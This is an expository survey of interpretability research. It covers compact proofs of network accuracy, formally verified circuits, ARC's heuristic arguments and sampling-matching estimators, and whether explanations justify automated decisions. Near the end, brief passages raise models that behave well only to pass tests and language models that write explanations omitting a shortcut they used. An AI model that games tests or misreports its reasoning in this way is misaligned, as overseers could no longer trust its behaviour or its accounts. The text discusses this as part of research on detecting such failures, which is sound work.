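Knowing how a network is organised can often let a verifier skip most of the enormous number of cases it might need to check using the weights alone. Suppose a larger loan model has 20 yes-or-no features. Ten feed one hidden unit, the other ten feed a second, and the model approves the loan if either unit is on. Running the model on every possible application takes 2²⁰ runs, about a million. Checking each unit on its own 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of features, and then checking the four combinations of the two units, takes 2,052 checks and is enough to determine the model's decision on every application.

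*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses proofs to test how well researchers understand a network. If they know how it works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The better they understand it, the shorter the proof should be, and the closer the proven accuracy should be to its true accuracy.

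### A program that returns a guarantee

A proof of this kind has two parts:

1. A program reads the network's weights and returns a number b.
2. A mathematical argument shows that, for any weights at all, b is no higher than the network's true accuracy.

The full proof consists of this argument and a record of running the program on a particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure the tightness of the bound by dividing b by the true accuracy.

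A program that always returns 0 gives a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy and takes no computation, but the bound is useless. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Neither requires any understanding of the network, so a good explanation has to make it possible to prove a high bound with little computation.

The program must never assume that an explanation is correct. If researchers believe that some weights are negligible, the program still has to calculate how much those weights could reduce the model's performance. A false explanation therefore leads to a low but valid bound.

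Testing a sample of inputs takes less computation but gives no such guarantee. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies networks designed so that researchers can convert them into readable Python code. Some of the resulting programs answered every sampled test correctly, yet a formal verifier found inputs on which they failed, including one that consisted of seven copies of the symbol 4.

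### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP block. Their average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs was 99.92%.

In these networks, the head attends more to larger numbers, then copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. If the input is 30, 30, 30, 31, the 31 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 30s share the rest.

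The order of the numbers hardly matters. With the position-dependent part of the attention calculation deleted, average accuracy was 99.93%. Copying is reliable for numbers above about 7, and all four numbers are smaller than that in only about 0.01% of inputs. A direct path also carries the last number to the output without using the head, but it contributes almost nothing.

### Long and short proofs

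Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" strategy and 100 "sub-cubic" ones. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how fast the work grows with the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

| Proof | Knowledge it uses | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | The network consists of separate paths, and order hardly matters | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
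| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on a number's size, and the direct path is weak | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each number. If a mixture of smaller numbers could push a wrong answer above the right one, one of those numbers, repeated, could do it too. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover [12, 40, 7, 25], for instance, it checks inputs such as [12, 40, 12, 25] and [7, 40, 7, 25]. It also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly matters to the model's output.

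The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every set of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the program treats them as a group and assumes they do as much harm as any member of the group could. It treats the direct path similarly, assuming the most harmful last number. The program counts an input as wrong whenever the worst combination would produce an error, even if no real input combines these effects. As a result, a network with an accuracy of 99.92% can have a bound of 70.2%.

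The bound depends heavily on how the program separates the parts. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number y. If y = 1, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. If y = 2, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The sum is therefore never below 9. Adding the lowest value of each part gives a bound of only 0 + (−1) = −1, because the two values come from different y. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part changes the lowest values to 10 and −1, which gives a bound of 9. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound was only 34.9%.

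The last column of the table shows the number of unexplained dimensions, which are the values one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ of them, because there are 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same type, bounds also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, although in the clearest case the closeness of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation.

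These results support the link between understanding and short proofs, but how tight the bound is also depends on the proof writer's skill. The averaging trick doubled the bound while the numbers of operations and unexplained dimensions stayed about the same.

### How small errors add up

Researchers studying a circuit can remove a part by setting it to its average value, but to prove a guarantee they have to assume the most damaging value the part could take, because some input might produce it.

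Suppose the original loan model has an extra hidden unit that nobody understands, which adds between −0.3 and +0.3 to the final sum. Without it, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and the model approves when the sum exceeds 0.5. An error of 0.3 can't change any decision, so one can still prove that all eight are correct. With two such units, the error could reach 0.6, which could turn a sum of 0 into an approval and a sum of 1 into a refusal. Only the applicant with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor has a sum of 2, so only that decision can still be proved correct, and the proven accuracy falls to one in eight. With six such units, it falls to zero. The real accuracy could still be 100% in both cases if the units always cancelled out.

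Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention calculation, which multiplies several matrices, each close to a much simpler one. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the bound worthless. Multiplying out the matrices first solves the problem but requires the operations that the proof was supposed to save. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers.

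Depth makes matters worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper on compact proofs, uses the bound

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23.

### Judging rival explanations

Compact proofs can help when researchers disagree about how a network works. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined such a disagreement in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine members of a group, which is a set with a suitable rule for combining any two members into a third. In the main example, the members are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

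Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each hidden unit treats rearrangements in the same family (coset) alike. One such family is all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and the network has hidden units for each pair of these vectors. If this description were exact, the score of each possible answer would depend only on how that answer differed from the right one. A single run would then settle all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their program uses this as follows:

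1. Build an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats every other answer.
3. Calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the differences between the two networks' scores can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also give the right answer.

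They tested 100 networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and gave a bound of 100%. The new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%, with about half the networks near 100% and the rest near zero. The coset explanation gave 0% every time.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, hidden units that should have shared a vector used different ones, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no unit. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%. This figure may be somewhat too high because they looked for faults after seeing the poor bounds, but anyone can check the weights for these faults.

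The coset explanation scored 0%, but it is correct that the hidden units treat families of rearrangements alike. It got this score because it doesn't specify how the units work together, and the program had to assume the worst about everything unspecified. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation cannot be true, and the results again supported it. Passing the intervention tests was therefore weak evidence for the explanation in this case, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it. With compact proofs, by contrast, a tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a loose bound is inconclusive.

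### Opening the last black box in modular addition

Earlier studies had worked out most of the algorithm by which small networks do clock arithmetic, but not how the MLP block carries out its step. For the "Pizza" networks, which average two positions on a circle, researchers had established what the block does only by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that it approximates an integral. Each hidden unit contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

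∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, c is a possible answer, and k is one of the network's frequencies. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the integral runs over a full circle of angles φ. The result is largest when c is the right answer.

Knowing the mechanism makes a short proof possible. Yip and colleagues set aside a part that is easy to calculate, then show that the slope of the remaining curve is at most 2, so a narrow rectangle cannot differ from it by much. Adding up the possible errors takes one step per hidden unit, however many inputs there are. For the network they studied most closely, they proved that the relative error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%.

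Any bound below 100% is informative, but these are loose. Where rectangles overlap, the excess partly offsets nearby gaps, and Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate by how much. The bounds also cover only how well the block approximates the integral, so they don't prove the network's accuracy.

The analysis explained how these networks handle pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza method is weak. Most hidden units also have a weaker component at twice their main frequency, which helps with those pairs.

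### Circuits with provable guarantees

Researchers can also use proofs to check whether a circuit matches the network it comes from. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits in image networks by deleting one part at a time, much as others search for sufficient reasons by deleting features. They use a verifier called α-β-CROWN to obtain three guarantees:

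- **Input robustness.** The circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input in a region around certain images, with the deleted parts fixed at a value such as zero.
- **Patching robustness.** For those images, the outputs stay close even if the deleted parts take any values that inputs in a region could produce.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no unnecessary parts.

To check input robustness, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount. To check patching robustness, they give the network a separate input and pass its activations to the deleted parts of the circuit.

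There are several definitions of a minimal circuit, some stricter than others. Suppose two parts cancel each other out. Deleting either one changes the output but deleting both doesn't, so a search that tries one part at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. This condition holds when they require both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed.

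They compared circuits certified for input robustness with ones that a similar search found by testing sampled inputs.

| Task | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
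| Position of a taxiing aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were necessarily robust because the search deletes a part only when the deletion passes verification. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that about one to three extra parts were enough to prevent this. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits passed. The ordinary searches took less than a second on average.

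Each guarantee covers only inputs close to particular images, and it doesn't explain what the circuit's parts do. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search will find the same circuit after limited changes to the dataset.

### What does a short proof show?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. The method also works on any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. A tight bound from a short proof is hard to get by luck, since the proof covers every input.

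A short proof is evidence that an explanation captures real structure in the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the network. If software writes the proof, it could be short and still make sense to nobody. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. The failed proofs about group operations were more instructive, because they led researchers to find networks that worked differently than they had believed.

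The method also requires a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "return the largest number" but not for "give helpful advice." One can instead try to prove that a language model predicts the text in a given dataset well.

### Can the method leave toy models?

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that compact proofs and certified circuits have so far been limited to small models. One reason is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general method that can in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers.

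For a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the recipe gave informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. The recipe assumes that one feature dominates each neuron at a time and counts the influence of the other features as error. Penalising this influence during training raised the dominant feature's average share from 30% to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%.

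Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verifiers to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to interpret language models. For each layer of GPT-2, they bound how far these replacements can differ from the original when someone swaps words for synonyms. The bounds were larger in later layers, but deliberate attacks also found larger gaps there, so loose bounds do not fully explain the increase.

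Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bound in its objective reduced the proven gap by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. GPT-2 may be partly responsible, because it changed its next-word prediction after 21% of single-synonym replacements. Verifying the whole model would require every possible output of each layer to fall within the range already checked for the next. The ranges that Ladner and Althoff can check are still too small for this.

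Another option is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) wanted to prove that a network the size of GPT-2 closes a quotation with the right kind of mark. He simplified the network, replaced some attention heads with short programs and adjusted how their outputs feed into the rest of the network. A circuit with three connections then passed every check on 1,280 prompts in about a minute. The proof applies only to the rebuilt network and those prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

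Writing the proofs may become easier, since Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to make theirs checkable by computer. Accumulating errors are a deeper problem, because if there is no short reason why they cancel, even a perfect prover cannot find one. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case.

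## Can an argument weaker than proof explain a network?

A proof must allow for the worst case, so it could guarantee only one of the loan model's eight decisions once the model had two unexplained units. A weaker argument could instead estimate how many decisions are correct. Suppose each unit adds 0.3 to the final sum for half of the applications and subtracts 0.3 for the other half, and nothing suggests that the two are related. Both would then push in the harmful direction a quarter of the time, leaving each of the other seven decisions with a 3/4 chance of being correct. The expected number of correct decisions is therefore 1 + 7 × 3/4 = 6.25. This estimate would rise to eight if examining the weights showed that the units' contributions always have opposite signs, and fall to 4.5 if they always had the same sign.

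### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to make this kind of reasoning precise. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for ways to predict and prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems. Their basic rule is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y],

where E stands for an average. One applies the rule to any two quantities until an argument points out a link between them, then revises the estimate. They call such reasoning a heuristic argument.

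Mathematicians already use arguments weaker than proof to reason about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so a first estimate of the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. After this and smaller corrections, the estimate is about 30% higher. The first estimate for x and x + 1 would also be 1/(ln N)², but one of the two must be even, so both can be prime only when x = 2.

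The method depends on a network's internal structure. For example, suppose all eight combinations of features are equally likely, and we want to estimate how often each of the two loan models approves a loan.

- In the first model, *u* is on 1/4 of the time and the guarantor entry 1/2 of the time. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, which is exactly right.
- In the second model, each hidden unit is on 3/4 of the time, and the model approves when both are on. Treating them as independent gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, which is too low.

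The second estimate is wrong because both units receive the guarantor entry. Adding this fact to the argument lets us treat the two cases separately. With a guarantor, both units are always on. Without one, each is on half the time, so both are on 1/4 of the time. The average of 1 and 1/4 is 5/8. Christiano and colleagues describe a small circuit where ignoring a shared input causes a larger error, giving an estimate of 30/64 when the true value is 16/64.

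*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) sets the goal of finding a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a question and any set of arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it would give an answer even without a valid proof. The paper lists six properties that the estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and repeating an argument should not change its estimate. According to the paper, no known estimator had all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

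Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. This would be a serious weakness if a developer could choose which arguments to submit about its own model.

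The estimates can also be confident and wrong. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the method at first gives a probability of 1 that a solution in positive whole numbers exists, but there is none. Mathematicians found that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones, so the probability drops to 0. The first estimate allowed for chance but not for an unnoticed link between solutions.

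### Why not just run the model?

The usual way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on random inputs. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because a large enough sample reflects every link in the model, including those nobody has noticed. They object that sampling doesn't explain why the average is what it is. It works just as well on a program deliberately scrambled to be unreadable.

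Heuristic arguments and sampling can be compared to two directions of reasoning about causes. A heuristic argument goes forwards, from a model's structure to its outputs. With sampling, we reason backwards from some outputs, guessing that something in the structure makes the others similar.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network whose structure suggests an average output of 0, but which returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. An estimator that reasons only forwards would change its estimate for only those 100 inputs, so with 20 yes-or-no features it should give an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does always return 1, this estimate is far too low, and it stays far too low until the estimator receives an argument that explains the pattern.

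Sampling is the safer choice for ordinary questions about average behaviour. A forward argument is most useful when the event is too rare to turn up in a sample. Suppose a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply them.

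### Carrying an estimate through a network

One can estimate a network's average output without running it by tracking a summary of its activations from layer to layer. The simplest method, mean propagation, tracks little more than the average of each activation. Its crudest form fails badly because it treats the factors of a product as independent, even when they are the same number. If z is a random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, this method estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

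Covariance propagation also tracks covariances, which measure how far pairs of activations rise and fall together. It works like this:

1. Start with the means and covariances of the inputs.
2. At each layer, work out what multiplying by the weights does to them. If W is the table of weights and Σ the table of covariances, the new covariances are WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This step is exact.
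3. Assume that the results follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and calculate what the activation function, such as ReLU, does to their means and covariances.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and return the mean of the output.

For example, suppose a unit subtracts one activation from another and applies ReLU, and both activations have mean 1 and variance 1. If they are independent, the difference has variance 2, and the unit's average output is about 0.56. If their covariance is 0.5, the difference has variance 1, and the average output falls to about 0.40. If the two activations are always equal, the average output is 0.

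The third step introduces the error, because real activations are not exactly Gaussian. Cumulant propagation reduces this error by also tracking higher-order cumulants, which measure relationships among three or more activations that their means and covariances don't capture. These cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution. They are usually small in a wide network with random weights, because each unit sums many weakly related activations, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution.

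### The matching sampling principle

ARC needed a standard for judging such methods, and in 2025 it chose sampling. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture. In simplified form, it holds that for each network design there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation not much longer than the list of weights, such that the estimator

- takes no more time than running the network on a given number of random inputs,
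- has an average squared error no larger than sampling would have with that number, and
- is "mechanistic".

Running the loan model on 100 random applications would typically estimate its approval rate to within about 5 percentage points. The estimator would have to match that accuracy in the time that 100 runs take.

The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because some facts have no explanation beyond chance. Suppose a network's output depends on just 10 of its 100 yes-or-no inputs, and the network happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should identify the 10 inputs that matter, but the estimator still has to try the combinations to find the 49%. If there is time to try only half of them, it will do slightly better than sampling. The Alignment Research Center expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to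 exploit.

As stated so far, the conjecture is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. ARC's full version therefore splits the input into two parts. It fixes one part, the context, at a random value, and the estimator must estimate the average output over the other part. A context of 100 yes-or-no entries has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average, so an explanation of limited length cannot list them all and the estimator has to work out the average for the given context.

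The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. It means roughly that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, and as a rule of thumb, the estimator should not use random or pseudorandom samples. The principle depends heavily on this word, because sampling meets the other two conditions. A summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't serve as one until someone defines "mechanistic".

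### The result for random networks

ARC's researchers have met the standard for one kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs and random weights, which such networks have before training.

Let n be the width (the number of units in each layer) and ε the acceptable typical error. Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² operations in total. The best version of cumulant propagation takes about n/ε² operations, so it is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and it applies only when ε is small compared with the width. It also leaves out constant factors, which can be large.

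The experiments used ReLU and other common activation functions. For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than 1/100 of the operations. With two hidden layers, it needed around 1/1,000 of the operations.

The method can safely ignore only some correlations. In a wide random network, two different units have a covariance close to zero, so a rough formula is good enough. But a unit is perfectly correlated with itself, and the same formula gives an error in its variance that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore treated such terms separately. When they removed this and a related correction, the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

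The results for rare events may matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to estimate the probability that a unit's final value exceeds a high threshold, with about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling that many runs is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. For extremely rare events, it was also no better than guessing zero.

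The method is less accurate in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight, while the error of sampling would stay the same. In networks with eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Errors still build up across layers, as they do in worst-case proofs, but here extra width can compensate.

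The method was also often slower than sampling in actual running time, partly because the researchers had not optimised their code. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as only the base case of a larger plan, since a random network has learned nothing.

### From random to trained networks

Training can make particular links among many activations important, including links that the method ignores. The estimator would then need extra information about which links to track, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls advice. In late 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even on these networks.

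Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the next steps ARC hopes to take. Software would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it forms and turn it into advice for an estimator, which would calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Further training would then reduce that probability. If this worked, developers could train a model to avoid a failure that had never occurred in any test.

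In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used such estimates, and no sampled inputs, to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

ARC is now unusual in aiming for a complete account of what a network has learned. According to Lindsey, the Anthropic team moved away from that aim partly out of concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

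### Is it an explanation if nobody can read it?

The Alignment Research Center does not expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because only the estimator would use it.

Erasmus and colleagues would say this doesn't matter, because an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. Beisbart and Räz, who define explainability in terms of understanding, would ask which questions it helps a person answer. A machine-readable explanation could do fairly well on that test. Someone could ask how often the model would fail if the inputs changed in a certain way, and get a number. But the refused applicant who asks why they were refused would get no reason they could follow.

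Another doubt is that the explanation is as long as a list of the network's weights, which seemed a poor explanation even of the small loan model. Unlike the list, a good explanation in ARC's sense would let an estimator answer questions that would take far too long to answer by running the network, such as the probability of a failure as rare as one in a billion. The doubt doesn't apply to random networks, because the weights and a general method are enough and the explanation can be empty.

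Christiano and colleagues also want to count length against an explanation. An exhaustive check of every input proves what a circuit does, but each step seems to work out by coincidence, so the reader ends up with as many mysteries as before. They suggest, as a rough measure of quality,

log(estimated probability of the fact, given the argument) − length of the argument.

An argument scores higher on this measure for making a fact unsurprising and lower for each step it takes. An explanation with a trillion entries could therefore score well only if it accounted for an enormous amount of otherwise surprising behaviour.

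A heuristic argument is a justificatory explanation, even though the claim it supports may be false. It also gives weaker grounds than a compact proof, where a false explanation can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to check the explanation it receives, so a false explanation could produce a wrong estimate without warning. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable if the procedure that writes explanations during training is accurate on average. A regulator who received an explanation from a developer would also have to trust that procedure.

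### Can anyone find such explanations?

ARC's plan assumes the no-coincidence principle. As *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* states it, every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Christiano and colleagues looked for evidence in a random sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution that they had no formal standard for a good argument and were judging their own arguments.

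A former ARC researcher has published a detailed criticism of the plan. One of its counterexamples concerns the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain square grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

The more serious objection is about what a network learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why the text did. Anyone explaining the model has to accept some facts of this kind without explaining them. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, they will miss a model that behaves well only to pass tests. The critic saw no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

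It was also unclear how to decide when the search for explanations should stop. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could spend all its time rediscovering physics and never reach the part of the model responsible for deceptive behavior.

ARC has changed its position since then. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world, preferably the simplest ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would look for simpler facts that underlie it. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. The explanation would describe the structure that the model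 learned, and the estimator would work out the remaining details when someone asked about them.

This reply separates the two problems more clearly but solves neither. Nobody has shown how to find such an explanation for a fully trained network, and simple facts about data may be hard to separate from a model's internal mechanisms. ARC's executive director puts the chance that finding explanations will be about as easy as training the models below 50%. In 2026, the director put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, while the critic puts it close to zero.

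Researchers can test the idea on games without real-world data, because the rules of a game are fully known. Wu and colleagues point out that, if the conjecture is right, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

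## When does an explanation show that a decision was right?

An applicant who is refused a loan may know exactly how the model reached its decision and still think the decision was wrong. Showing that it was right requires reasons that justify refusing people like this applicant, and those may not be the reasons the model refused.

### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human actions. A motivating reason is the one that led someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not anybody acted on it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who fears that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

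Whatever caused a model's output is the closest thing the model has to a motivating reason. For the refused loan, that cause is the past default. The normative reason for refusing, if there is one, is that loans to people who have defaulted before lose money.

Babic and colleagues use the distinction to argue against post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP:

1. A good explanation of a decision gives the motivating reason for it.
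2. Post-hoc methods fit a simplified model after the decision, and this doesn't reveal how the original model worked.
3. They therefore promise a motivating reason and fail to provide one.
4. At most they provide a normative reason, and not reliably, because the fitting procedure takes no account of morality.
5. People can give normative reasons for a decision without knowing how the model reached it.
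6. People affected by automated decisions should therefore have a right to a justification, which matters more than a right to an explanation.

The fifth step has precedents in law and medicine. An appeal judge normally reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and doesn't ask what actually led the trial judge to the decision. Doctors trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee trust. If a simple and otherwise fair formula for allocating kidneys penalised patients who drive red sports cars, people who understood it would trust it less.

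The second step is too broad. LIME fits a simplified model, but anyone with access to the loan model can check that it would have approved the loan if the default had been cleared. That is a true statement about what the decision depended on, even though someone worked it out after the decision.

Another of the paper's examples shows that justifications can depend on causes. A hospital short of resources decides to treat the sickest patients first, and then finds that it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in black patients. The hospital might find out which is true by re-examining the patients it refused, without looking inside any model, but it would still be looking for the cause of the disparity.

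### Can everyday reasons be enough?

Zerilli defends many of the explanations that Babic and colleagues reject. A council that bans tall buildings might explain that it wanted to protect local parks and believed the ban would do so. People don't also expect an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that if a machine takes over a human job, explanations of this kind should usually be enough for the machine too.

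Zerilli relies on what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, and so expect it to choose one of the best moves. Likewise, the loan model "believes" that people with a past default and no guarantor won't repay, and "wants" to avoid bad loans. Zerilli does not think machines literally have beliefs, but the description is useful if it helps people predict what the machine will do.

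An explanation must be short enough to understand and must predict the system's outputs much better than chance. Zerilli holds that meeting these conditions is often enough to let someone who knows the field judge whether a decision was justified. For example, LIME revealed that an image model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who knows about wolves can see that "It believes that snow means a wolf" is a bad reason, even though it is not a full account of the network.

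Zerilli accepts that some cases need more. People may learn that a model relies on a correlation without knowing whether the correlation makes sense. Engineers who want to repair a fault also need to know how the system works.

The second condition is too weak for some disputes. An explanation can cite race even though the model used only age and criminal history, as may have happened with ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Zerilli grants that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. A court deciding whether the model used race would get the wrong answer from it.

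Zerilli also assumes good faith because he considers the systems he discusses too simple to deceive anyone. That assumption is reasonable for a model that sorts loan applications but poor for language models, which can take a shortcut and write an explanation that leaves it out.

### MYCIN and XPLAIN

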